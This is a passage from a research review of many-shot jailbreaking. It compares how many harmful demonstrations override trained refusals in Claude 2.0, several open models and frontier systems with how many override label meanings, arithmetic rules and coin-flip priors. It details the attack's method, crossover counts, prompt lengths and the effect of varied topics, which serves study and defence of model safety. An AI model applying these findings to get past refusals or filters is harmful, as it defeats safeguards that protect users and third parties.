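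Arora and colleagues do not conclude that language models are Bayesian learners. They say their results are compatible with that view, but that laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. They also fitted their own law to a model before and after instruction tuning to see which terms changed. This comparison is relevant to how safety training affects the curve.

### The dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian

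Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) concluded in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that it is not. Their argument rests on the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter.

Suppose a learner has seen 50 tosses of a coin and estimates a 60% chance of heads. It then simulates 100 more tosses from its own predictions, repeats this many times, and makes a new prediction after each run. The prediction will rise or fall in individual runs, but a Bayesian learner's average prediction must stay at 60%, because simulated tosses carry no information about the coin. If the average drifts, the learner is treating its own output as new evidence.

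Falck and colleagues ran this test on models of the time, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 tosses, continuations of 25 more tosses mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Continuations of 100 tosses fell outside the range more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records that paired a symptom with a disease. In another test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian learner's would.

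These results seem to rule out exact Bayesian inference in the models tested, but they are weaker evidence against approximate Bayesian inference. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, 22% of runs of 25 tosses would contain an error, and so would 63% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues kept the runs short and removed outliers because of this problem. The data sets were also small and artificial. A martingale test examines how a model responds to text that it generated itself, whereas in an override experiment the researcher supplies the demonstrations. A model could therefore fail a martingale test and still follow the belief model closely in an override experiment.

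A related objection is that the order of the examples affects a model's predictions. A Bayesian learner's prediction should not depend on that order if it carries no information. Yet even in the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, traced such effects to positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in the text. On their account, a model departs from Bayes' rule on a particular ordering but comes close to it on average across orderings.

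Chlon and colleagues also compared models with a simpler learner that predicts from observed frequencies alone. After three heads in three tosses, that learner would give heads a probability of 100%, while a Bayesian who began with no preference among possible coins would give it 80%. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian's, most clearly when there were few examples. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' observation that their model describes averages over many prompts better than individual results. For refusals, it means that a predicted crossover at 36 demonstrations would describe a typical prompt, and particular sets of demonstrations could succeed with far fewer.

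A more recent challenge concerns how firmly a model holds a belief. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a fair coin, but one more head should raise the estimate to 60% in the first case and only to 51% in the second. Li, Wu and colleagues measured this firmness in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) by showing models some evidence, adding 16 new tosses, and calculating how many new tosses the old evidence counted as. They presented the old evidence as either a full sequence of tosses or a summary of the counts. A Bayesian would treat both forms the same, so 64 old tosses should count as 64 new ones in either form.

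Nine open models weighted 64 earlier tosses as if there had been between 20 and 53 when the tosses were given as a sequence, and between 9 and 151 when they were given as a summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. When they reasoned in writing before answering, three of the open models wrote out the counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. They then weighted the earlier tosses as 58 to 67 in both forms. Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons first, and Gemini 4 Argon also came close to 64.

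Written reasoning can thus bring a model much closer to Bayes' rule on a counting problem. It is less clear that it would do so for refusals, where there is no agreed total to write down and reasoning might instead lead a model to notice that a request is harmful.

### A description or a part of the model

A prior could be a number in a formula that predicts behaviour, much as an economist might assign a shopper a "preference" for tea without claiming anything about the shopper's brain. It could also be a quantity that the network computes and uses, which a researcher could find and change. A formula that fits override curves well supports only the first, descriptive reading.

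*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence that models can compute such quantities. Balcells and colleagues prompted six open models with long sequences of two or three different letters. A hidden Markov model generated each sequence by moving between hidden states, and its current state determined how likely each letter was. A Bayesian observer would track the probability of each hidden state, and the researchers looked for those probabilities in the models' internal activity.

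Balcells and colleagues could read the probabilities off the models' activity, explaining between 83% and 99% of the variation at the best layer. When they overwrote the activity with the pattern for a different set of probabilities, the models' predictions moved to match, but inserting a random pattern did not have this effect. So the networks seem to use something close to a Bayesian belief. The researchers caution, though, that they chose sequences the models predicted well, and that the activity might represent some other quantity from which the probabilities can be calculated. Their result also concerns a belief formed within the prompt, while a refusal prior would have to come from training.

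Li and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about stored evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, they steered the model's estimate of the coin by changing its activity at only the last few tosses of a sequence. The new estimate persisted through a neutral passage about a library. After 16 further tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with 42% and 43% for an estimate based on real tosses. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept the steered estimate about as well as a natural one.

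They suggest that models don't keep a running count of the evidence for a belief, but recompute its strength each time from the text in context. Steering at every position, however, added a constant to the log odds that new evidence did not remove, as the belief model assumes. Safety training changes the weights, which affect every token, so a trained refusal is probably more like this constant than like a single adjustment. If so, b is a reasonable description of the effect of training, even if the network contains no record of how much training produced it.

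Li and colleagues did not test trained dispositions, but they propose an experiment that would. A researcher would fine-tune two copies of a model to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, and then give both the same contrary evidence. If one copy changed its prediction after less of that evidence, two assistants with identical refusal rates could also have very different crossover points.

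## How many demonstrations does it take to override a refusal?

Claude 2.0 needed between 64 and 205 demonstrations before it answered most requests for help with deception. In Anthropic's tests, 64 demonstrations produced harmful answers to fewer than half of the requests in every category, and 205 produced them for 61% of the deception requests. In later studies of other models, the number needed to get harmful answers to most requests ranged from one to more than 128.

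### Claude 2.0 in 2024

The harmful requests covered violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination and regulated content. Five demonstrations had no visible effect on the rate of harmful answers, while 256 consistently produced harmful answers. The rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens, so the experiment found no plateau. A separate group within the team repeated the test with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and reached the same conclusions.

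All of this evidence about refusals comes from one model. Anthropic also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, but only on yes/no personality questions.

Anthropic also compared five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of the undesired answer. This worried Anthropic because developers were building ever larger models. But the negative log-likelihoods in the main comparison are around 1 or lower, far too low for long harmful answers, so it must have used short ones. Since Anthropic's other comparison used insults, it's less certain that size steepens the curve for refusals of harmful requests.

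The range of topics in the demonstrations mattered a great deal. Claude 2.0 kept refusing requests about deception when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category. But when they came from every category except deception, it answered those requests about as often as it did after demonstrations from the deception category. Most of the other categories showed the same pattern.

This makes sense if demonstrations are evidence about how the assistant behaves. A long run of answers on one topic is equally consistent with an assistant that answers anything and one that makes an exception for that topic. Demonstrations on varied topics rule out the second possibility. But the result fits poorly with the simplest version of the belief model, which has one starting value b for refusal as a whole. Claude 2.0 behaved as if it had a separate default for each topic, and only demonstrations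 on varied topics shifted all of them.

Varied demonstrations may not help as much against other models. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with six single-topic sets of demonstrations and one mixed set, and the mixed set had no consistent advantage. They suggest that the disagreement might come from the source of the demonstrations. Theirs came from existing public datasets, while Anthropic's were written by a model without safety training and so were probably newer to the model under test. Most of their prompts also contained a written instruction, which may have had some of the effect that variety had on Claude 2.0.

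### Small models and very long prompts

Some models need very few demonstrations to override their refusals. In *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024) tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on harmful requests in Italian. On average, the models gave unsafe answers 68% of the time after one demonstration and 84% after 32. Most had passed the crossover point before the second demonstration, so later demonstrations had little refusal left to reduce. The two Qwen 1.5 models gave fewer unsafe answers at first and changed more as demonstrations were added.

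One of the six models, Gemma 2B, gave fewer unsafe answers at 32 demonstrations than before. Pernisi and colleagues read its output and found that it had become nonsense, which the automatic classifier counted as safe. A compliance curve can therefore fall or level off because the model can no longer write a usable answer.

Kim and colleagues tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, filling the same length with 128 long demonstrations, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. The success rate depended mostly on the total length of the prompt, and the number of demonstrations affected only the length at which the success rate began to fall. The evidence account doesn't predict this, because if each demonstration were one unit of evidence, 2,048 of them should have moved the models much further than 128.

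That decline is a second problem for both the power law and the belief model, because in both of them an extra demonstration can only raise compliance. In many of the curves, compliance rose early, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. Kim and colleagues connect the fall with the general loss of performance that other researchers have found in long contexts, and incoherent answers like Gemma 2B's may also have contributed.

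Most of these curves combine the effect of the demonstrations with that of the instruction, so they support only cautious conclusions. When the instruction was harmless, the models resisted for most of the range and weakened mainly near the maximum length. Still, the study raises the possibility that refusals become less reliable in long prompts for reasons other than accumulated evidence. An experiment that only adds demonstrations can't separate the effect of accumulated evidence from that of prompt length, because every added demonstration also makes the prompt longer.

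### Four open models in 2026

Dai and Patel provide the most useful recent curves. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Google's Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with between 4 and 128 demonstrations. They took 1,404 harmful requests from three public collections and presented each with two random draws of demonstrations, which gave 2,808 answers per condition. They used a separate classifier, WildGuard, to identify refusals.

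With no demonstrations, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3% of the requests, OLMo with 15.7%, Gemma with 22.4% and Llama with 33.8%. These rates are high because the collections include requests that aren't harmful enough for some models to refuse. Part of any rise in compliance as demonstrations are added may therefore come from borderline requests rather than those a developer would most want a model to decline. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only 50 requests that the models they screened had refused.

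Llama, OLMo and Gemma all complied more often as the number of harmful demonstrations increased, though OLMo's rise was more moderate. In contexts of 64 demonstrations that mixed harmful requests with harmless ones, Llama complied with about 41% of the test requests when 32 demonstrations were harmful and about 51% when 48 were. Gemma passed 50% with 16. The harmless demonstrations somewhat reduced both models' compliance, so the same number of harmful ones alone would probably have had a larger effect.

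Gemma started out refusing more often than Llama, but its refusals gave way after fewer demonstrations. Sixteen harmful demonstrations shifted Gemma's log odds of refusing by about 1.5, while 48 shifted Llama's by about 0.7. A model's refusal rate on ordinary single requests is thus a poor guide to how many demonstrations it takes to override its refusals, at least in this small sample. The three models also differ both in how often they refuse at the outset and in how much each demonstration shifts their refusals.

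The results from the four models are also inconclusive about the effect of size. Gemma is about four times as large as Llama and moved further, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding, but OLMo is about as large as Gemma and moved less. The models come from different developers with different training recipes, which probably matter more than size.

### What a flat curve can show

GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rate stayed low with up to 128 demonstrations. Because OpenAI publishes the model's weights, researchers can run it without a surrounding safety system, so the resistance must come from the model itself.

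With 2,808 answers per condition, sampling error is only about one percentage point either way, so a rise as large as Claude 2.0's over its first 64 demonstrations would have been obvious. Dai and Patel also made a sharper comparison, using harmless demonstrations that were close rewrites of the harmful ones. Replacing some or all of these with harmful demonstrations made no significant difference to GPT-OSS-20B at any length. When the harmless demonstrations were ordinary chat, the difference was statistically clear at 128 demonstrations, but overall the harmless ones, not the harmful ones, slightly raised compliance. Demonstrations of harmful compliance therefore seem to have almost no effect on the model over this range, which is the best evidence so far for the separate-gate hypothesis.

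The result leaves many questions unanswered, mainly because Dai and Patel measured compliance rather than NLL. Suppose that GPT-OSS-20B readily answers a tenth of the requests, and that for the rest, 128 demonstrations raise the probability of an answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The average compliance rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the log-odds of answering those remaining requests would have moved halfway to the crossover point.

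A rise too small to notice on a plot could also matter at greater lengths. If the rate had gone from 10.3% to 12% over the 128 demonstrations, the belief model with α = 0.5 would put the crossover at about 20,000 demonstrations. At 350 tokens each, that is 7 million tokens. With α = 0, where later demonstrations count as much as earlier ones, the crossover would come at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 560,000 tokens, which fits into a million-token prompt. Both curves would look flat up to 128. (So would a true gate.)

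Dai and Patel cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters, so their longest contexts contained at most 256,000 characters, or very roughly 64,000 tokens. The longest prompts Anthropic tested in 2024 were about the same length. Dai and Patel's study shows that one model resists prompts about as long as those that overcame Claude 2.0's refusals, but it didn't test longer ones.

No experiment has established why GPT-OSS-20B differs from the others. Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained it specifically to withstand long series of harmful demonstrations. Such training can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose even though Meta, according to Kim and colleagues, reported using supervised fine-tuning to improve Llama 3.1's defences against many-shot jailbreaking. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons in writing before it answers, which might help it identify a harmful request whatever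 came before it.

#### The judge's part in the curve

A flat curve can also come from a judge that fails to detect compliance. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) compared several language models as judges, and its reference labels marked 30 answers to demonstration-based prompts as compliant. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters detected none of the 30, so it would have produced a flat line at zero for any model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama detected 24, and GPT-OSS-20B detected all of them.

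Dai and Patel used the same judge for all four models, and it registered clear rises in three of them, so the judge is unlikely to explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B. Differences between judges are a much bigger problem for comparisons between studies. The 61% for Claude 2.0, the 84% for the small models in Italian and the 51% for Llama-3.1-8B come from three different judges and three different sets of requests, so they shouldn't be ranked.

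The number of attempts also matters. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 answers to each of a set of unchanged harmful requests. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%, while a language model with more careful scoring instructions gave 50%. A request with only a 0.7% chance of a harmful answer each time has about an even chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 100 tries. So a refusal that looks complete in a single sample may have a small probability of failing even without demonstrations. The default hypotheses would predict this, but so would a gate that occasionally fails.

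### Current frontier models

Nobody seems to have published a curve showing how compliance changes with the number of demonstrations for the leading commercial models of 2026. Developers mostly report resistance to a mixture of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two such tests. The first uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Other models wrote these prompts, and half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. In the second, an attacker converses with Astra and adapts to its answers. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on both tests and is also more robust across longer interactions. This last result is the closest the card comes to addressing how many demonstrations it takes to override a refusal.

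The second test produces a curve, but its horizontal axis is the number of separate attempts. A model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This curve falls even if nothing accumulates in the context, so it doesn't give the exponent or crossover point of an override curve.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. The comparison probably overstates the improvement a little if the cybersecurity tests resemble the fixed prompts in the system card, because those were designed to defeat earlier models. More importantly, a single refusal rate doesn't show whether Astra is less likely to comply before it sees any demonstrations or whether each demonstration has less effect on it. Astra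 might need many more demonstrations than Sol before it complies, or the extra training might mostly help against other kinds of jailbreak.

#### Outside filters

People rarely use these models without other safeguards. OpenAI describes three layers of protection: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that monitor the system, and later detection of misuse. The tests in the system card switch off the production safeguards, so they measure only the trained refusals. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes a clearer separation of these layers at Anthropic, where the two products are the same model and Fable has classifiers added. If a long series of demonstrations failed on Fable but succeeded on Mythos, the classifiers would explain the difference.

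Even a simple safeguard outside the model can have a larger effect than the differences between models. When Anthropic surrounded the prompt with a warning against jailbreaks, Claude 2.0's rate of compliance with deception requests after 205 demonstrations dropped from 61% to 2%. The warning didn't change the weights, but it was part of the context, so it could count as evidence for refusing. A classifier that blocks answers doesn't depend on how the model weighs such evidence, so it can keep compliance low at any prompt length while the model's own refusal remains an ordinary default.

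For this reason, Kim and colleagues left most commercial models out of their study, except Gemini 1.5 Pro, because Google lets users turn its filters off. Anyone outside the companies who wants to measure a current frontier model faces the same obstacle. A flat curve from a commercial service could come from the model or from its filters, and the developers are the ones who can test the model without the filters.

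## How many demonstrations does it take to override the meaning of labels and fixed answer habits?

Some language models reverse the meaning of a label such as "positive" after eight demonstrations, while others still use it in the ordinary way after 32. Claude 2.0 needed more than 64 demonstrations before it answered most requests for help with deception, so a label's meaning seems to be a weaker default than refusal. But researchers have mostly tested labels on smaller or older models, often with very few demonstrations, and they disagree about what counts as reversing a label.

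### Losing a meaning and overriding it

In a flipped-label test, every demonstration has the wrong label, but the experimenter scores the model's answers against the true labels. If the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy well below 50% means the model has overridden its prior and follows the flipped labels. Accuracy of about 50% means it has lost the prior but has not adopted the flipped labels.

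A model can score 50% by following each rule on half of the reviews, in which case it has reached the crossover point. It can also score 50% by guessing or by giving every review the same label, in which case it may have learned from the demonstrations only to stop giving its usual answers.

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) used this distinction to compare models of very different sizes, up to 540 billion parameters. The models came from three OpenAI families (GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex) and two Google families (PaLM and Flan-PaLM). The six tasks had two labels each and included judging film reviews, detecting hate speech and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per label, or 32 in all.

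Only large models overrode the labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it followed the flipped rule more than three-quarters of the time. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models dropped to about 50% and no further, even at 175 billion parameters, and small models in the other families changed little. (Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM after instruction tuning, never went clearly below chance.)

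Wei and colleagues varied the proportion of flipped labels but kept the number of demonstrations at 32, so their results don't show how overriding depends on the number of demonstrations. The crossover point for text-davinci-002 must lie below 32. GPT-3 might have crossed over at 64 demonstrations, or it might never have done so.

A small model could also fail this test because it learns little from each demonstration, regardless of how strong its prior is. Wei and colleagues checked this by replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning to overcome. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On two of the harder tasks, the smaller Codex models were near chance with eight demonstrations per label, while the largest scored above 80%.

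Much of the small models' resistance therefore probably comes from slow learning. In the belief model, slow learning would correspond to a low γ (how much each demonstration counts) rather than a very negative b (the starting log odds). The prior still mattered, since models almost always learned "foo" and "bar" more easily than flipped labels.

The same check would be useful for refusals. If GPT-OSS-20B also failed to pick up flipped or nonsense labels, its flat compliance curve would reflect weak learning from examples and would provide little evidence about how it refuses.

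### Whether the old meaning ever disappears

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested models with every number of demonstrations from zero up to the most that fit in each model's prompt. This took little compute because a language model predicts every token from the ones before it. In a prompt with 100 labelled examples, the model's prediction for the 50th label is a test with 49 demonstrations, so one pass through the prompt tests every number from 0 to 99.

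Kossen and colleagues tested open models from the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Large models learned to predict flipped labels well above chance, but they remained less certain of them than of ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations stopped narrowing the gap before the prompt was full. The researchers concluded that demonstrations can't fully remove the effect of label meanings learned in pretraining. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped when there were few demonstrations, but made no difference when there were many.

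The remaining gap varied a lot. It is measured as a difference in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a model gives one label all the probability and, in natural logarithms, 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. On film reviews, flipping the labels raised entropy by 0.52 for Llama 2 7B and by 0.17 for Llama 2 70B. For comparison, a model choosing between two labels has an entropy of 0.52 when it gives its preferred label a probability of 79%, and 0.17 when it gives it 96%. So the gap was small for the larger model on this task. But for sorting news into four topics, the gap was 0.75 for the 7B model and 1.00 for the 70B model.

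These gaps may not be permanent. The prompts of 2023 models were short, and a curve that is still improving slowly can look flat near the end of a short prompt. The old meaning may also not be the only cause of the gap, because a swapped rule could be harder to apply reliably. In the Bayesian scaling law, this would be a lower p, the probability of the demonstrated answer once the model has settled on the task. Kossen and colleagues' control does show that the old meaning slows learning, since models learned the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" faster than flipped ones.

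No developer trained these models to keep the usual meaning of "negative" when examples contradict it, yet their curves still levelled off. A plateau alone would therefore be weak evidence that a separate gate controls refusals.

Kossen and colleagues also dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. Part of the disagreement comes from the measure, because accuracy can miss changes in probability. If flipped demonstrations reduce the probability of the true label from 95% to 60%, the model still answers correctly and its accuracy doesn't change. Kossen and colleagues found such changes in probability in 7-billion-parameter models. They also used different models, so both sets of results may be right.

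### Two studies of small models

Two studies from late 2025 appear to disagree about whether small models can learn flipped labels at all. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks and concluded that they can't. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that all seven of their models could, although each had only about 1 billion parameters.

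Krishna Kumar's conclusion depends mainly on a "semantic override rate", which was exactly zero for every model and task. The introduction describes this rate as the share of answers that are correct under the flipped labels, but the formula counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label. For a hostile review, the answer would have to be both "negative" and "positive", which is impossible, so even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score zero.

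The share of answers that followed the flipped labels is a better measure, and it wasn't zero. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was 51.6% on IMDB and 52.6% on SST-2, two collections of film reviews, after eight demonstrations. Krishna Kumar's accuracy figures for SST-2 also show how quickly the models moved:

| Model | No demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 90.5% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
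| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.4% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.2% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

The base Llama model crossed over between four and eight demonstrations, and it ended well below 50% accuracy on IMDB and on a hate speech task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was roughly at the crossover point after eight flipped demonstrations, which moved its log odds of giving the flipped label by about 2.3. Every model in the table was still losing accuracy between four and eight demonstrations. Because the experiment stopped before accuracy levelled off, it can't support the claim that small models are unable to flip their labels.

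In Krishna Kumar's data, demonstrations also weakened a prior without overriding it. On a task with four news topics, the demonstrations shifted every label to the next topic in a cycle. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy was 43.9% after eight of these demonstrations, compared with 85.6% after eight correct ones. But only 20.8% of its answers followed the shifted labels, less than the 25% expected from guessing. About a third matched neither the true labels nor the shifted ones. The model saw only about two examples of each topic, which may not be enough to work out the cycle.

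Wang and colleagues used between 4 and 32 demonstrations on 16 tasks that involve understanding a passage, such as classifying sentiment or hate speech. They scored answers against the flipped labels, and all seven models scored higher with demonstrations than without them.

This measure is lenient, unlike Krishna Kumar's strict one. Suppose a model with no demonstrations gives the true label 70% of the time on a two-label task, so it scores 30% against the flipped labels. If demonstrations raise that score to 45%, the model has gained 15 percentage points but still gives the true label 55% of the time. A positive gain therefore shows that demonstrations moved the model, but not that it reached the crossover point.

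The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible. Demonstrations pull small models towards flipped labels, and how far depends on the task, the number of demonstrations and the model. Model size seems to matter less within this range, because Gemma-3-12B moved less on film reviews than the 8-billion-parameter base Llama model.

Two of the seven models Wang and colleagues tested, Mamba and Mamba2, are state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Two more combine both methods. Anthropic's simplified explanation of the power law relied on an attention head. Mamba and Mamba2 have no attention heads and still moved towards the flipped labels, so attention can't be the only way for demonstrations to compete with a default. However, the models with attention gained the most as the number of demonstrations grew.

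### Examples that all have the same answer

Demonstrations can also create a habit by accident if they all have the same answer. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, on labeling short descriptions as "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models labeled descriptions of dogs correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstration labels were balanced.

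Liu also varied how many of the eight demonstrations had the label "cat". Qwen3-8B still labelled 42% of the dogs correctly when seven demonstrations had that label, but none when all eight did. In Pythia-1B, a smaller model, accuracy stayed at zero when Liu doubled the number of demonstrations with the same label to 16.

Liu interprets the sudden drop as a threshold at which the model commits to a belief. Bayes' rule predicts a similar drop without a threshold. Eight "cat" labels are consistent with the hypothesis that the answer is always "cat", but a single "dog" label refutes it. The strength of a series of demonstrations therefore depends on which hypotheses it excludes as well as on its length.

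A further experiment used five nonsense words as labels. The models put between 42% and 67% of the probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". In Xie and colleagues' account, a model infers a concept that the examples share. Liu argues that the result contradicts this account because random nonsense labels share no concept. But the result doesn't seem decisive, since a model could also infer the pattern "answer with one of these five words".

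Liu's experiments on the networks' internal activity are more informative about what happens to the default. In Pythia-1B, the probability of "dog" was 0.443 with balanced labels and 0.048 with uniform labels. When Liu replaced the attention activity in three of the 16 layers with activity recorded on a balanced prompt, the probability rose to 0.431. In Llama-3.2-1B, the correct answer was almost always readable from the middle layers, but later layers replaced it. This suggests that demonstrations can outweigh a default answer while the network still computes it. The Llama result needs some caution, though, because accuracy also fell with balanced labels, from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the output.

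The same problem affects ordinary multiple-choice tests. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) rearranged the options in five worked computer science questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. The example answers were still true, but small models' scores changed significantly, and the effect persisted in larger models.

### Arithmetic

Pretraining text contains far more evidence for ordinary arithmetic than for most label meanings, so arithmetic might be unusually hard to override. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways, such as swapping two digits or adding a constant to every result. The models saw up to 512 worked examples but were not told the rule. With no examples, they scored about 20%, because the ordinary answer was still correct for about a fifth of the questions.

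| Model | No examples | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.7% | 42.3% | 51.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% |

Eight examples were enough for GPT-5, a 2025 model that reasons before it answers, to get about two-thirds or more of the altered questions right. Most of the other models also gained more from the first eight examples than from the next 504. A power law would produce this pattern, but the errors suggest another cause as well. Models given few examples mostly erred by reverting to ordinary arithmetic, but as the examples increased, they made new mistakes while trying to apply the altered rule.

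A flattening accuracy curve can therefore mean that a model has abandoned its default but can't carry out the replacement. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 71.4% when O'Brien and colleagues stated the rule and gave no examples, but only 47.2% with 512 examples and no stated rule. It had more trouble working out the rule than abandoning ordinary arithmetic. This problem is probably smaller for refusals, because "answer the question" is an easy rule to infer and most models can already follow it.

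O'Brien and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version that had extra training in mathematics. As the number of examples rose from 8 to 64, the ordinary version improved from 29.1% to 34.7%, while the math-trained version fell from 25.3% to 20.4%. One explanation is that more training on a default makes it harder to override, as both default hypotheses predict for refusals. But the extra training may have made the model worse at learning from examples in general, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

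In-context examples can also override a model's expectations about images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on real images and on counterfactual ones, which conflict with what a model would expect from its training. For a 235-billion-parameter model, 16 examples raised accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on counterfactual images but only 2.9 on real ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, both should have improved about equally. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with a smaller gain of 15.1 points, but on one task 16 examples made an 8-billion-parameter model worse at counterfactual images.

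### Coin flips

Language models' preference for heads over tails is a harmless habit with very little training behind it. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked open models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and all of them favoured heads. Base models generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias.

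Examples worked better than the statement. Three flips in the prompt brought the models' predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, though even 100 flips didn't close the gap entirely. The models' 70% preference for heads was a weak default, with log odds of only 0.85, so this result is little evidence of how many examples it would take to override a strong one.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how models combine old and new evidence, using 50 flips from a coin that favoured heads followed by 50 from one that favoured tails. The results best matched a Bayesian learner that gradually forgets. Each new flip multiplies the weight of everything before it, including the initial preference, by a discount factor. For Llama-3.1-8B the factor was 0.88, so the accumulated evidence never weighs more than about eight new flips, and the initial preference keeps only about 8% of its weight after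 20 flips.

In the belief model, by contrast, the starting log odds b never fade, and later demonstrations count for less than earlier ones. Claude 2.0's refusals lasted much longer than Llama's preference for heads. The factor of 0.88 may also overstate the forgetting, since it comes from a sequence in which the coin changed halfway through. Li and colleagues' measurements of how models weigh earlier tosses imply a much longer memory.

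Larger models can change their predictions more than Bayes' rule warrants. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models often changed their predictions too little. The larger ones distinguished the coins better but frequently overshot, giving heads or tails a probability close to 100% when the evidence supported a more moderate one. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear benefit from size in the Pythia family, which goes up to 12 billion parameters. If overshooting also occurs with refusals, a large model could reach its crossover point after fewer demonstrations than Bayes' rule would predict from its prior.

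## Do refusals resist longer than personas and flipped labels?

It took fewer demonstrations to change Claude 2.0's answers to personality questions than to override its refusals. But some of that gap may come from the difference in answer format, since the model only has to say yes or no to a personality question but has to write a whole harmful answer in the refusal tests. Comparisons on other models have similar problems.

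### Personas in yes/no answers

Anthropic asked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B questions about malevolent traits such as psychopathy. About 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models to adopt the trait almost completely, so each model must have reached its 50% crossover point with fewer.

Claude 2.0's persona answers had changed almost completely by 128 demonstrations. Its refusals of deception requests gave way somewhere between 64 and 205, so at 128 they were probably near the crossover point. The gap is much larger in tokens, because 128 persona demonstrations, at about 30 tokens each, take up less than 4,000 tokens, while 64 to 205 demonstrations of harmful answers take up roughly 22,000 to 70,000.

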